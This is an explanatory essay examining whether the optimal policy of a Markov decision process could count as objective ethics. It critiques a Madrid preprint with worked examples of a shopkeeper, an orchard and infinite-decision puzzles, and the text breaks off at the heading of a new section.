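# Optimal policies and objective ethics: whether a best way to behave exists, and whether it would be morality

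## What is an optimal policy, and who has called it objective ethics?

An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that does at least as well as every other rule, whatever situation the agent starts in. The idea comes from the mathematics of sequential decisions, which grew out of operations research in the 1950s and now underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards it receives. Under fairly mild conditions, an optimal policy provably exists. A similar but older question in moral philosophy is whether there is a right way to behave, and whether it holds regardless of what people think or want.

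In *From computational ethics to morality* (2023), Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho of the Universidad Pontificia Comillas in Madrid proposed the name "objective ethical principles" for the policy that is optimal given an agent's conditions. They argued that people can learn this policy by trial and error. How much their argument establishes depends on what the mathematics of optimal policies covers.

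### A shopkeeper and her scales

A shopkeeper sells flour by weight. Each day her customers either trust her or shun her, and she can give honest weight or short weight. When they trust her, honest weight earns her 3 and keeps their trust. Short weight earns 5, but half the time somebody notices, and customers shun the shop from the next day. The few who still come then bring in 1 if she gives honest weight and 2 if she gives short weight. While the others shun her, each day of honest weight has a one in five chance of winning them back, and short weight has no chance.

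This is a small Markov decision process, or MDP. The situations (trusted, shunned) are its states, and the two ways of weighing are its actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, earnings of 3 count as 2.7 if they come tomorrow and 2.43 if they come the day after.

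The word "Markov", after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The shopkeeper's past therefore affects what happens next only through whether she is now "trusted" or "shunned". If customers forgave a first offence but never a second, the model would need a third state for a shopkeeper with one offence behind her.

A policy says what the agent does in each state. Its value from a state *s* is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there onward:

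$$V_{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

Here π is the policy, *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the state and the action on day *t*, *R* is the reward function, and 𝔼 takes the average over the chances involved. A shopkeeper who always weighs honestly and starts out trusted gets 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. One who always cheats gets 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 if she starts out shunned. If she starts out trusted her value *V* solves *V* = 5 + 0.9(½*V* + ½ × 20), which gives about 25.5. Leaving aside rules that toss a coin or look back at earlier days, there are four policies to compare:

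| Policy | Value if trusted | Value if shunned |
|---|---|---|
| Honest in both states | 30.0 | 22.9 |
| Honest when trusted, short when shunned | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Short when trusted, honest when shunned | 25.3 | 19.9 |
| Short in both states | 25.5 | 20.0 |

Giving honest weight in both states is the optimal policy, because its value is at least as high as every other policy's from every state. A shopkeeper who gives honest weight while customers trust her, but would cheat if they shunned her, also gets 30 if she starts out trusted, because they never shun her. Her policy isn't optimal, because she does worse if she starts out shunned.

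On the day itself, honesty lowers the trusted shopkeeper's reward by 2. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, make the general point that an action with a bad reward can still be good for the agent overall if it belongs to the optimal policy. They add that when the reward represents the agent's self-interest, the actions in the optimal policy are right *given her self-interest*.

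If the shopkeeper is impatient, with γ = 0.5 and everything else as before, her optimal policy is to give short weight in both states. While customers trust her, this policy is worth 8 to her, compared with 6 for constant honesty. It is optimal in exactly the same sense that honesty was optimal for the patient shopkeeper.

### What "objective" usually means in ethics

Philosophers define moral realism in weaker and stronger ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), all versions hold that moral claims are attempts to state facts and that at least some of them are true. Many also hold that these facts do not depend on human thought. From here on, "moral realism" means this stronger view, that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or prefers. As Dancy puts it in *Moral realism* (2011), everyone agreeing that an action is right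 would no more make it right than everyone agreeing that a bomb is safe would make it safe.

Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true only relative to something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* identifies this as the moral standard of a person or group. A relativist can hold, for example, that "polygamy is morally wrong" is true relative to one society and false relative to another. This example comes from an older edition of the entry.

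Kant distinguished hypothetical requirements from categorical ones. A hypothetical requirement, such as "Weigh honestly if you want your customers back", binds only those who have that aim. A categorical requirement binds people whatever their aims are. Suppose the shopkeeper retires tomorrow, leaves town and cares nothing for her reputation. If she must still weigh honestly today, the requirement on her is categorical.

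Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho reduce the philosophical debate to realism against relativism, which they admit is a simplification. It leaves out realism's main opponents in the encyclopedia's account, who are non-cognitivists and error theorists. Non-cognitivists think that moral claims express attitudes and do not state facts. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts but all fail to do so. Defeating relativism would therefore not be enough to establish realism.

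### The evolutionary background

The Madrid authors present their work as a contribution to evolutionary ethics, the attempt to explain morality by natural selection. On this account, selection shaped the human moral sense because that sense encourages cooperation and harmony within groups. They add cultural evolution, in which ideas and habits change as they pass from one generation to the next. Innovation and diffusion play roughly the roles that mutation and crossover play for genes. They also add multilevel selection, the thesis that selection acts on groups as well as individuals, so that families, companies, social classes and countries may all be under selection at once.

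The paper uses multilevel selection to argue that there can be a top level of selection, which it takes to be humanity. Treating humanity as the top level is the paper's own extension of the idea, and the paper does not explain it. Selection ordinarily needs a population of rivals, some of which do better than others, and it is unclear what humanity as a whole competes with.

Philosophers more often use this evolutionary material against moral realism than for it. The encyclopedia's article on realism credits Richard Joyce with the argument that moral thought evolved to promote cooperation and survival and gives no access to moral truth. Sharon Street argued similarly that either our evolved beliefs match the moral truth by a miraculous coincidence, or there is no moral truth for them to match. David Enoch replied that the match is no mere coincidence if cooperation and social bonds are themselves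 morally valuable. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho do not discuss Street's dilemma, but their proposal implies another reply, which depends on the ethical policy being the same thing as the policy that best serves survival. If it is, then it is no surprise that creatures that evolved to survive have some grasp of it.

That "is" also moves from one kind of inquiry to another, since an account of why people came to cooperate is descriptive and an objective ethic is normative. *Computational ethics*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, defines descriptive ethics as the study of the moral beliefs and behaviour that actually exist, and normative ethics as the study of what is right and wrong. *Origin and evolution of morality*, a Spanish-language paper on biology and ethics, also treats the descriptive and the normative as separate levels at which evolutionary results can be relevant, and it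 lists the naturalistic fallacy (roughly, the mistake of inferring values from natural facts) among the challenges to face.

Awad and colleagues want to put ethics into algorithmic form both to engineer machines that behave acceptably and to understand human moral judgment. The Madrid authors distinguish their work from computational ethics by saying that they have no machines to build and want only to understand how people reach ethical judgments. Awad and colleagues share that second aim, so the two groups' aims differ less than the Madrid authors suggest.

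The larger difference is where the moral standard comes from. Awad and colleagues give the example of kidney exchange, in which an algorithm matches donors to compatible patients. An obvious goal is to maximise the number of transplants, but several solutions can reach the same maximum and give the kidneys to different people. Awad and colleagues use moral principles and people's considered judgments to choose among them, then revise both the principles and the algorithm in light of the results. They therefore use moral judgment to check the optimum, whereas the Madrid proposal defines "ethical" as whatever is optimal once somebody has fixed the reward.

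### The argument in five premises

Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho do not number their steps, but the argument comes apart fairly cleanly.

1. A finite, discounted MDP is an adequate model of human choice. People have finitely many possible actions, perceive finitely many situations and receive bounded rewards.
2. Every MDP of this kind has an optimal policy, and indeed one that always picks the same action in the same state.
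3. Given the reward function, the optimal policy is the ethical one.
4. If the reward is survival, and above all the survival of humanity, the optimal policy is objective.
5. Agents can learn the optimal policy from experience.

They conclude that an objective ethic exists, that human beings can follow it, and that they can learn it.

The second premise is a theorem from Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs. The fifth relies on two theorems. One, by Watkins and Dayan, concerns Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state and updates its estimates after every step. The other is the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to adjust a policy to raise its expected reward. The remaining premises are about people and ethics, and no theorem of reinforcement learning could prove them.

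The authors give reasons to think the first premise is plausible. They grant that the world may contain a nearly infinite number of states, but argue that an agent has only a partial picture of it and adapts that picture as it acts. They also argue that rewards are bounded, because the brain does not produce infinite dopamine.

Their discussion of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, conflates two ideas. The first is the neuroscientific hypothesis that dopamine mediates reward and drives motivated behaviour, for which they cite recordings of neurons that respond to unexpected rewards and to cues that predict them. The second, known in reinforcement learning as the reward hypothesis, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. The recordings support the first idea but provide very little evidence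 about the second, which concerns all goals, including moral ones. The authors say, correctly, that their main conclusions would survive a subtler reward than dopamine because the theorems do not depend on any particular reward function, but this also means that the neuroscience adds nothing to the proof.

The third premise, which can be called the identification claim, is that the optimal policy for an agent's conditions is the objective ethics for that agent. The paper gives very little argument for it. After stating the existence theorem, it says it will "take this to mean" that one can always distinguish an ethical policy, "the optimal given the reward", from an unethical one. This reads as a stipulation about how to use the word "ethical", and a stipulation does not show that the optimal policy has the authority people usually claim for morality.

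An earlier section of the same paper describes the ethical theories that different reward functions produce. According to the paper, a reward that takes in all of humanity leads to utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one that maximises overall happiness. A reward that depends only on the individual leads to ethical egoism, on which each person should pursue her own well-being. The paper also describes a hierarchy of objectives, modelled on multilevel selection, that runs from the individual through small and large groups to humanity. It allows personality and taste to filter the reward, much as economists let utility functions differ between consumers. The existence theorem holds for all of these rewards, so it does little by itself to settle which ethical theory is right.

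The argument therefore depends mainly on the fourth premise. The authors choose survival because it fits evolutionary ethics, and they think the case becomes clearer at the highest level, where some policy maximises humanity's chances of surviving.

They acknowledge several weak points. They call the whole model a metaphor and describe it as stylised and overly simplistic. They note that human decision-making may be far more complex than Q-learning, since people can reason about consequences they have never experienced. They also report the criticism that MDPs neglect context, memory and differences between individuals. They attribute relativism between individuals or cultures to differences in the reward function, since some people value some things more than others do. In the conclusion they name the reward function as the main point needing further reflection, and observe that humans sometimes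 endanger their own survival when they think it necessary. These are large concessions for a paper with "the existence of an optimal behaviour" in its subtitle, and the one about relativism bears directly on whether the ethics is objective.

### One word, several uses

Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho write about defining a reward "in an objective manner, using the formal language of mathematics". Objectivity in that sense is easy to achieve, since one can write anybody's preferences, even a thief's, in mathematical notation.

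In the abstract, "objective ethical principles" means whatever is optimal given an agent's conditions. By that definition, the impatient shopkeeper has objective ethical principles too, and following them means cheating. That short weight maximises her discounted earnings is a fact, and she could be mistaken about it. But the fact is relative to her reward function and discount factor. If "moral standard" is read as "reward function", this comes close to the encyclopedia's definition of relativism.

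When it reaches Q-learning, the paper calls the optimum "the optimal global objective ethic in the MDP that represents our world". The phrase recalls Hans Küng's search for a global ethic of values that all cultures and religions could share, which the paper cites in its introduction. Here "objective" describes a single standard for everyone. The existence theorem establishes that each MDP has an optimal policy, but it doesn't follow that one policy is optimal for all MDPs. A single standard therefore requires a single MDP, with a single reward, that represents the world for everyone.

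### The standing of the paper

The work is a preprint, and there is no sign that a journal or conference later published it. An August 2024 copy of the computer-science bibliography dblp lists Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho's paper only as a preprint. The first author's web page, *Publications*, had no journal version in May 2026, but it also omitted the preprint, so its lack of a journal version is weak evidence.

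No one seems to have published a reply to the Madrid argument either. The closest discussions are two criticisms of other approaches that also bear on it. Knoks and Slavkovik examine a trend in the design of artificial agents that treats moral good and evil as further goals for a user to specify and a reward function to encode. They argue that morality is a separate domain and would need a different reward function from the one for self-interest, because what is best for an agent is sometimes morally bad. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object to judging the ethics of a learning system by scalar returns (a single summed number) and would instead look for stable dispositions that persist when incentives or partners change.

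This preprint deserves more attention than an unanswered preprint ordinarily would because it spells out each step of an inference that is easy to make without noticing, from "there is a best way to act" to "there is a right way to act". Readers can therefore test each step separately.

The existence theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. Does an optimal policy still exist without those limits, and where one exists, is it unique? Can a single policy be best for agents who differ in their rewards, patience or circumstances? If the reward decides what counts as ethical, which reward is the moral one, and why should it be survival? Would the optimal policy for the right reward bind somebody who did not care about that reward, as a categorical requirement would? Can a sum of numbers account for promises, rights and prohibitions? The shopkeeper's model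 treats her customers only as probabilities, but real customers have policies of their own and may change them in response to hers. If the theorems on learning require endless trials, it is not obvious what they guarantee for a person who has one life in which to learn.

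## Does an optimal policy always exist, and is there only one?

Giving honest weight in both states was the best policy in both columns of the shopkeeper's table. If one policy had been best for a shopkeeper who starts out trusted and another for one who starts out shunned, neither would have been optimal. This conflict never arises in finite, discounted MDPs, a result that RL Theory's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* describe as somewhat surprising.

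An MDP with finitely many states, finitely many actions and a discount factor below 1 provably has an optimal policy, and at least one optimal policy prescribes a single fixed action for each state. That policy does at least as well as any policy that chooses actions at random or takes past events into account, so an agent that can tell which state it is in gains nothing from randomness or memory.

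### Proving the theorem

The proof in *Markov Decision Processes* (Szepesvári, 2023) starts with optimal values and gets to an optimal policy only at the end. The optimal value of a state is the least upper bound of the values that policies achieve from it. No policy exceeds this value, but some come arbitrarily close. It is finite because no discounted sum can exceed the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. For the patient shopkeeper, this bound is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. The definition doesn't guarantee that any policy reaches the optimal value of even one state, let alone that a single policy reaches it in all of them.

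The next step is to show that the optimal values, written *V* with a star, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s')\right]$$

Here *P* is the probability of moving to state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*. In this equation, the best an agent can get from today onward is today's reward plus the discounted average of the best it can get from tomorrow onward, if it chooses the action that makes this sum largest.

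The left side can't be larger than the right, because every policy has to take some action today and can then do no better than the optimal value of the state it reaches. The right side can't be larger than the left either, because an agent can take the maximising action today and then, from whichever state it reaches, follow a policy that comes within an amount ε of that state's optimal value. This combined policy falls short of the right side by at most γε, and ε can be as small as one likes. The agent can join policies this way because, by the Markov property, what it can achieve tomorrow depends only on tomorrow's state.

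The right side defines a procedure, *T*, that takes any list of guesses, one number per state, and returns a new list. The optimal values are a fixed point of *T*, meaning that *T* returns them unchanged. There is no other fixed point, because *T* shrinks the difference between any two lists by a fixed factor below 1. If two lists differ by at most *d* in any state, averaging over tomorrow's states cannot widen the difference, and multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γ*d*. Adding the same reward to both lists' scores does not change it. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen it either, because if every action's score changes by at most γ*d*, so does the best score. A procedure that shrinks differences this way is called a contraction.

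Two fixed points at a distance *d* would have to lie within γ*d* of each other, which is possible only if *d* is zero. Banach's fixed-point theorem adds that repeated use of a contraction leads to its fixed point from any starting list. For the patient shopkeeper, starting from zeros gives the following:

| Rounds of *T* | Trusted | Shunned | Best action if trusted | Best action if shunned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
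| 1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | Short | Short |
| 2 | 8.2 | 3.8 | Short | Short |
| 3 | 10.4 | 5.4 | Short | Short |
| 4 | 12.3 | 6.9 | Honest | Short |
| 5 | 14.1 | 8.2 | Honest | Short |
| 6 | 15.7 | 9.4 | Honest | Honest |
| Limit | 30.0 | 22.9 | Honest | Honest |

The numbers in the row for *n* rounds are also the most she can expect if she has *n* days of trading left. With three days left, her best choice is to cheat even the customers who trust her, but with six or more it is to give honest weight whatever they think of her. If there is a closing date, her best action therefore depends on how near it is, and a model with fixed rules for each state must include the number of days left as part of the state.

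It remains to get from values to a policy. In each state, choose an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation when the optimal values stand on the right. With finitely many actions there is always at least one. This is called acting greedily on the optimal values. Let π be the resulting policy, and let *T* with the subscript π be the procedure that uses π's action in place of the maximum. It too is a contraction, and its only fixed point is the value of π, since following π is worth today's reward plus the discounted value of following π tomorrow. But by the choice of π,

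$$T_{\pi}V^{*} = TV^{*} = V^{*}$$

The optimal values are therefore also a fixed point of this procedure. The procedure has only one fixed point, so the value of π equals the optimal value in every state, and π is optimal.

The mathematics is very secure. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, formalised the theorem so that a computer could check each step. They followed two chapters of the Puterman textbook that the Madrid authors rely on. The Madrid authors' conclusion is more open to question on whether the assumptions fit human life, and on what they infer from the theorem.

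### Ties

The optimal values are unique, but the optimal policy may not be. RL Theory points out that ties can be extremely common, since duplicating an action is enough to create one. If the shopkeeper can wrap the flour in brown or white paper, and nobody cares which, changing the paper in an optimal policy gives another optimal policy. She can also choose between the two at random, with any probabilities, so a single tie gives infinitely many optimal policies.

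But most ties disappear if a reward changes slightly. Suppose actions *a* and *b* tie for best in some state, and the reward for *a* in that state increases slightly. A policy that always chooses *b* there never collects the extra reward, so its value stays the same. A policy that chooses *a* gains at least the amount of the increase, which breaks the tie. If all the other rewards stay fixed, at most one value of the reward for *a* makes it tie with its best alternative. Rewards drawn independently from a continuous range would therefore produce a tie with probability zero.

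This argument assumes that the reward for each action in each state can vary independently. In Awad and colleagues' kidney exchange, the reward depends only on the number of transplants and not on who gets the kidneys, so the ties remain however highly one values a transplant. That is a reason to doubt the reward, but not to doubt that an optimal policy exists.

Non-uniqueness is a weak objection to an objective ethics, because few moral theories claim that there is exactly one right thing to do in every situation, and a realist can say that two actions are both objectively permissible. A more worrying problem is that a unique optimum can depend on small details. The patient shopkeeper should give honest weight when shunned, but only because it is worth 22.9 to her, against 22.6 for giving short weight once and then returning to honesty. If giving short weight to her few remaining customers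 earned 2.3 a day instead of 2, her optimal policy would be to cheat them, and it would still be unique.

### The orchard

The discount factor can have the same effect. Suppose that an owner can fell an orchard or tend it, and that the choice is final. Felling pays 10 now, for the timber, and nothing later. Tending pays nothing now and 2 in every later year, so its value is

$$2\gamma + 2\gamma^{2} + 2\gamma^{3} + \dots = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

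Felling is optimal at γ = 0.8, where tending is worth 8, but tending is optimal at γ = 0.9, where it is worth 18. The two tie at γ = 5/6, where both are worth 10, and adding a penny to the price of timber would break the tie. Two owners who agree about all the facts and prices can therefore have opposite optimal policies if they use different values of γ.

The shopkeeper's optimal policy changes twice as she becomes more patient. When γ is below 0.8, she gives short weight in both states. Between 0.8 and 5/6, she gives honest weight to customers who trust her and short weight to the few who remain when the rest shun her. Above 5/6, she gives honest weight in both states. The orchard example has the same figure by coincidence. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) states that in finite models, the range of discount factors divides into finitely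 many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

So there is always a last segment, reaching up to 1. A policy that is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1 is called Blackwell optimal. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has one, and Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) outline the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The value of a fixed policy solves a set of linear equations that involve γ, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is zero either everywhere or at finitely many points. For the orchard, the value of tending minus the value of felling is (12γ − 10)/(1 − γ), which is zero only at 5/6. Since there are finitely many states and finitely many policies that fix one action per state, there is a last point below 1 at which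 any two of these policies switch order. A policy that is optimal just beyond that point stays optimal for all larger γ below 1.

Grand-Clément and Petrik recommend Blackwell optimality for settings with no natural or known discount factor. Tending is Blackwell optimal for the orchard, and constant honesty is Blackwell optimal for the shopkeeper. To someone who thinks morality is about the long run, this looks like a way to get an answer without deciding how much the future counts.

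### Is discounting a moral choice?

The theorem takes the discount factor as given, and people choose its value for very different reasons. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that in some applications it is an artificial parameter that engineers introduce to make their algorithms work well, for example to ensure that learning converges. An engineer can reasonably choose 0.99 for that purpose, but the fact that a value helps an algorithm converge doesn't justify felling an orchard.

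Sometimes the discount factor represents a fact. Suppose that every year there is a one in ten chance that blight destroys the orchard for good. An owner who cares equally about every year's fruit should still weight each year by the probability that there will be any fruit, which gives the same sum as γ = 0.9. Evidence could show that he is wrong about the blight. This reading fits less well where the danger depends on what people do. If the reward is the survival of humanity, as in the Madrid proposal, a good policy would reduce the yearly risk of extinction. That risk belongs in the transition probabilities, because a constant discount factor would treat it as beyond anyone's influence.

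The remaining reason to discount is pure time preference, which gives a later benefit less weight only because it is later. A shopkeeper who discounts her own earnings this way is at worst imprudent, but discounting the welfare of successive generations counts some people for less because of when they live. At γ = 0.9 a year, a harm a century from now has less than 1/37,000 of the weight of the same harm today. Frank Ramsey complained in 1928 that favouring earlier generations could come only from a weakness of imagination. One could reply that people have special duties to those close to them in time, but that too would be a moral argument. Discounting in such cases is therefore a moral choice, and the optimal policy depends on it.

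Blackwell optimality doesn't avoid the choice. If felling paid a million instead of 10, tending would still be Blackwell optimal, because 2 a year outweighs a million when γ is above about 0.999998. If the timber were instead food that would save a million people from starvation, and the yearly 2 were a slight comfort for somebody in each later year, Blackwell optimality would still favour tending, since no single finite benefit can outweigh a small one repeated every year forever. Adopting the criterion therefore means taking a controversial moral position.

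Blackwell optimality isn't fully impartial between times either. A reward of 1 today is worth more than a reward of 1 tomorrow at every discount factor below 1, so a Blackwell-optimal policy would choose the earlier one. Using the long-run average reward per step instead removes this preference, but that average is unaffected by anything that happens in a finite period. An owner who let the fruit rot for a thousand years before picking any would have the same average as one who picked it from the start.

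The theorem's proof needs γ to be below 1, because that makes *T* a contraction. If impartiality means counting all times equally, it requires γ = 1, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists.

### Cases with no best option

The simplest problem with no optimal policy involves a single choice and no randomness. An agent picks a positive whole number *n* and receives a reward of 1 − 1/*n*. Picking 2 gives ½, picking 100 gives 0.99, and a larger number always gives more. The least upper bound of the rewards is 1, but no choice achieves it.

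An optimal policy can exist even when there are infinitely many states and actions. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, prove this for discounted models under certain conditions. The set of actions in each state must be compact, which roughly means that options cannot approach a limit that isn't itself an option. Rewards must be upper semicontinuous, which means that the reward cannot suddenly drop at a limit. Other conditions restrict how transition probabilities vary and how fast rewards can grow. In the number-picking game, adding an option called "infinity" with a reward of 1 would create a best choice. If its reward were 0, the set of actions would be compact but there would still be no best choice.

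One possible reply is that people have finitely many possible actions, as the Madrid paper's first premise states. That is plausible enough for a single decision, but a series of decisions between two actions can cause the same problem. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle, which the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983, about when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine. Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever.

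Suppose the wine is worth 1 − 1/*n* in year *n* and she doesn't discount. In any year, drinking next year is better than drinking now, but if she always waits, she gets nothing. Each step of the proof that used γ < 1 now fails. The optimal value of an unopened bottle is 1, which satisfies the Bellman equation, but so does a value of 7 in every year, so the fixed point is no longer unique. A policy that is greedy with respect to the correct values always waits, because the optimal value of waiting is 1 and drinking is always worth less, so she gets nothing, which is the worst possible result.

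Discounting solves her problem. At γ = 0.9, drinking in year *n* is worth 0.9 to the power *n*, times 1 − 1/*n*, which is highest in year four. There are still infinitely many states, one for each age of the wine, but the proof works as long as rewards are bounded and each state has finitely many actions. If the wine doubled in quality every year, however, the value of drinking in year *n* would grow as 1.8 to the power *n*, and again there would be no best year.

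With average reward and infinitely many states, there may be no best policy among those that fix one action per state, even when rewards are bounded. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) gives an example from Puterman's textbook. In each state *i* = 1, 2, 3, ..., the agent can stay, which gives a reward of 1 − 1/*i*, or move to the next state, which gives 0. An agent with one fixed action per state either stays at some state *i* and averages 1 − 1/*i*, or moves forever and averages 0. No such policy averages 1, though some come arbitrarily close.

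A policy with a memory does reach 1. The agent stays once in state 1, twice in state 2, three times in state 3, and so on, before moving to the next state. The unrewarded moves become rarer and the reward for staying rises towards 1, so the average reward does too. The best behaviour here depends on how long the agent has been in a state, as well as which state it is in. Xia and colleagues add that in other models with infinitely many states, even policies with a memory fail to reach the optimal value. Pitera and Stettner also report counterexamples to Blackwell's result with infinitely many states, unless one makes extra assumptions about how the states connect.

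Even in a finite, discounted model, the guarantee that some optimal policy assigns one fixed action to each state assumes that the agent cares only about average outcomes. Pitera and Stettner examine a criterion under which the agent also cares about risk, and find that the discounted optimal policies usually change over time. Discounting shrinks later stakes, so a cautious agent becomes less cautious and may take a gamble in year fifty that it would refuse in the same state in year one. If caution about disasters is part of acting well, as many people think, there may be no timeless rule of the form "in this situation, do that".

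### Infinite futures without discounting

An orchard that yields 2 a year forever is clearly better than one that yields 1 a year forever. Without discounting, both totals are infinite, so we can't rank the orchards by comparing totals. Economists who study fairness between generations have asked whether another measure could rank them. They look for a social welfare function, a rule that assigns a number to every infinite stream of welfare, with higher numbers for better streams.

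Two requirements seem hard to give up. Under the Pareto principle, a stream that is better for some generation and worse for none must get a higher number. Under intergenerational equity, the number must stay the same if two generations swap their levels of welfare. Economists already knew that no social welfare function could meet both requirements and also be continuous, meaning roughly that tiny changes in welfare never cause jumps in the number. *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* (Basu and Mitra, 2003) proved that no social welfare function can meet both requirements, even if it doesn't have to be continuous.

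To see why, suppose all the fractions between 0 and 1 are listed in some order, one for each generation. Each real number *r* between 0 and 1 then defines a future in which generations with fractions below *r* are well off and the rest are badly off. If one of the badly off generations becomes well off, the Pareto principle requires the number assigned to the future to go up, which leaves a gap between the old number and the new one.

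The future for any larger real number, *s*, contains all the well-off generations of *r*'s future and infinitely many more. By equity, swapping the improved generation in *r*'s future with one of these extra generations doesn't change that future's number. After the swap, *s*'s future is better than *r*'s improved future for some generations and worse for none, so its number lies above the whole of *r*'s gap. Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1. That is impossible because the real numbers in that range are uncountable and the fractions are countable.

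One could compare streams in pairs instead of assigning each a number. On the overtaking criterion, roughly, one stream is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This ranks the two orchards correctly. But *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) showed that no social welfare function can reproduce this ranking either. The criterion also leaves some pairs unranked. If one stream gives 1, 0, 0, 1 and another gives 0, 1, 1, 0, both repeating forever, the lead keeps alternating and neither overtakes the other.

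How much this undermines the idea of an optimal policy depends on the size of the model. Basu and Mitra's result concerns a measure for all infinite streams, and a finite MDP involves far fewer comparisons. In a finite MDP, Blackwell optimality always gives a best policy without requiring a particular discount factor, though it slightly favors earlier rewards. An agent in a finite world can therefore care a great deal about the distant future and still have a best policy. A best policy is no longer guaranteed if an ethics must be strictly impartial between generations and assign a single number to every possible future, as some longstanding moral views require.

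### When there is always something better

Under the Madrid paper's definition of "ethical", every policy for the EverBetter Wine is unethical, even drinking it after a thousand years, when it is worth 0.999. That is hard to believe. To work outside finite models, the definition needs an account of what to do when every option is worse than some other.

One reply is to settle for a near-optimal policy. Szepesvári calls a policy ε-optimal if its value in every state is within ε of the optimal value. In the number-picking game, anyone who picks 100 or more is within 0.01 of the upper bound. A near-optimal policy is often good enough in practice, but somebody has to choose ε, because the rewards and transition probabilities don't determine it. Whether a shortfall of 0.01 matters depends on whether the unit is a sip of wine or a million lives. Near-optimality also requires a finite upper bound.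 If the wine doubles in quality every year and γ is 0.9, its discounted value grows without limit, so no year is near-optimal.

Satisficing is the more general policy of accepting any option that is good enough. The usual objection is that it is odd to knowingly take less when you could have more without giving anything up. The objection is much weaker in the case of the wine, because everyone who drinks it gets less than she could have had. Pollock himself came to reject optimal plans as the goal of rational decision-making. *Plans And Decisions* (Pollock, 2005) argues that no definition of optimality for plans would make finding optimal ones the goal, and it describes decision-making as a process that never ends and has no precise target. This sensibly describes someone who adopts a decent plan and improves it as she learns more. But it doesn't tell the owner of the wine when to stop improving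 her plan, and if she replaces it whenever she finds a better one, she will never drink the wine.

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) offer a unified solution to several puzzles of this sort. The central one, Satan's Apple, concerns an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she is expelled from the Garden, which she wants to avoid above all. Satan points out that whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1. If she takes finitely many others, one more won't get her expelled, and if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled anyway and might as well have the extra apple. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and is expelled.

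Arntzenius and colleagues reply that Eve should reject Satan's inference if she has to choose her whole set of pieces at once. With finitely many options, an agent who should choose the best overall combination should also choose the better alternative in each part of it. With infinitely many options, there may be no best combination, so the inference fails. They think there is no single answer to which pieces she should take. If there is a finite upper bound, one can offer the vague advice to pick a large number. If there is none, even that advice requires an arbitrary threshold, and one can only rank the options, with two years of extra life a better choice than one, and three better than two.

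This reply seems the most defensible, partly because it is the most modest. It keeps every fact about which policies are better than which, and a moral realist could hold that those facts are objective. But it gives up the step from "better" to "right". Under such an ethics, Eve would do better to take a million pieces than ten, but no choice she made would count as doing what she ought to do.

In a harder version, Eve decides about the pieces one after another, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can irrevocably bind herself to a plan, such as taking the first million pieces and no more, she is in the same position as before. The binding has to be extremely robust, because even an independent one in ten million chance of weakening at each later piece would make her certain to take infinitely many. If she cannot bind herself, and is sure that taking a piece now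 has no influence on what she will do later, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take each piece as it comes. In their view, she is then expelled because she cannot bind herself, although she is perfectly rational.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, disputes this defence, which relies on the principle that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

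The dispute matters here because an optimal policy is a plan for all times, while people act one step at a time. This difference causes no trouble in a finite, discounted MDP, because the Bellman equation ensures that an agent who has followed the optimal policy so far never has a reason to leave it. The agent therefore doesn't need to commit to the policy in advance. Eve, however, has every reason to take one more piece after a million, and she will have the same reason after that. If ethics assesses whole policies, stopping at a million is still better than taking everything, whether or not Eve is able to stop, but it isn't optimal, because stopping at a million and one is better.

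## Is any one policy best for every agent?

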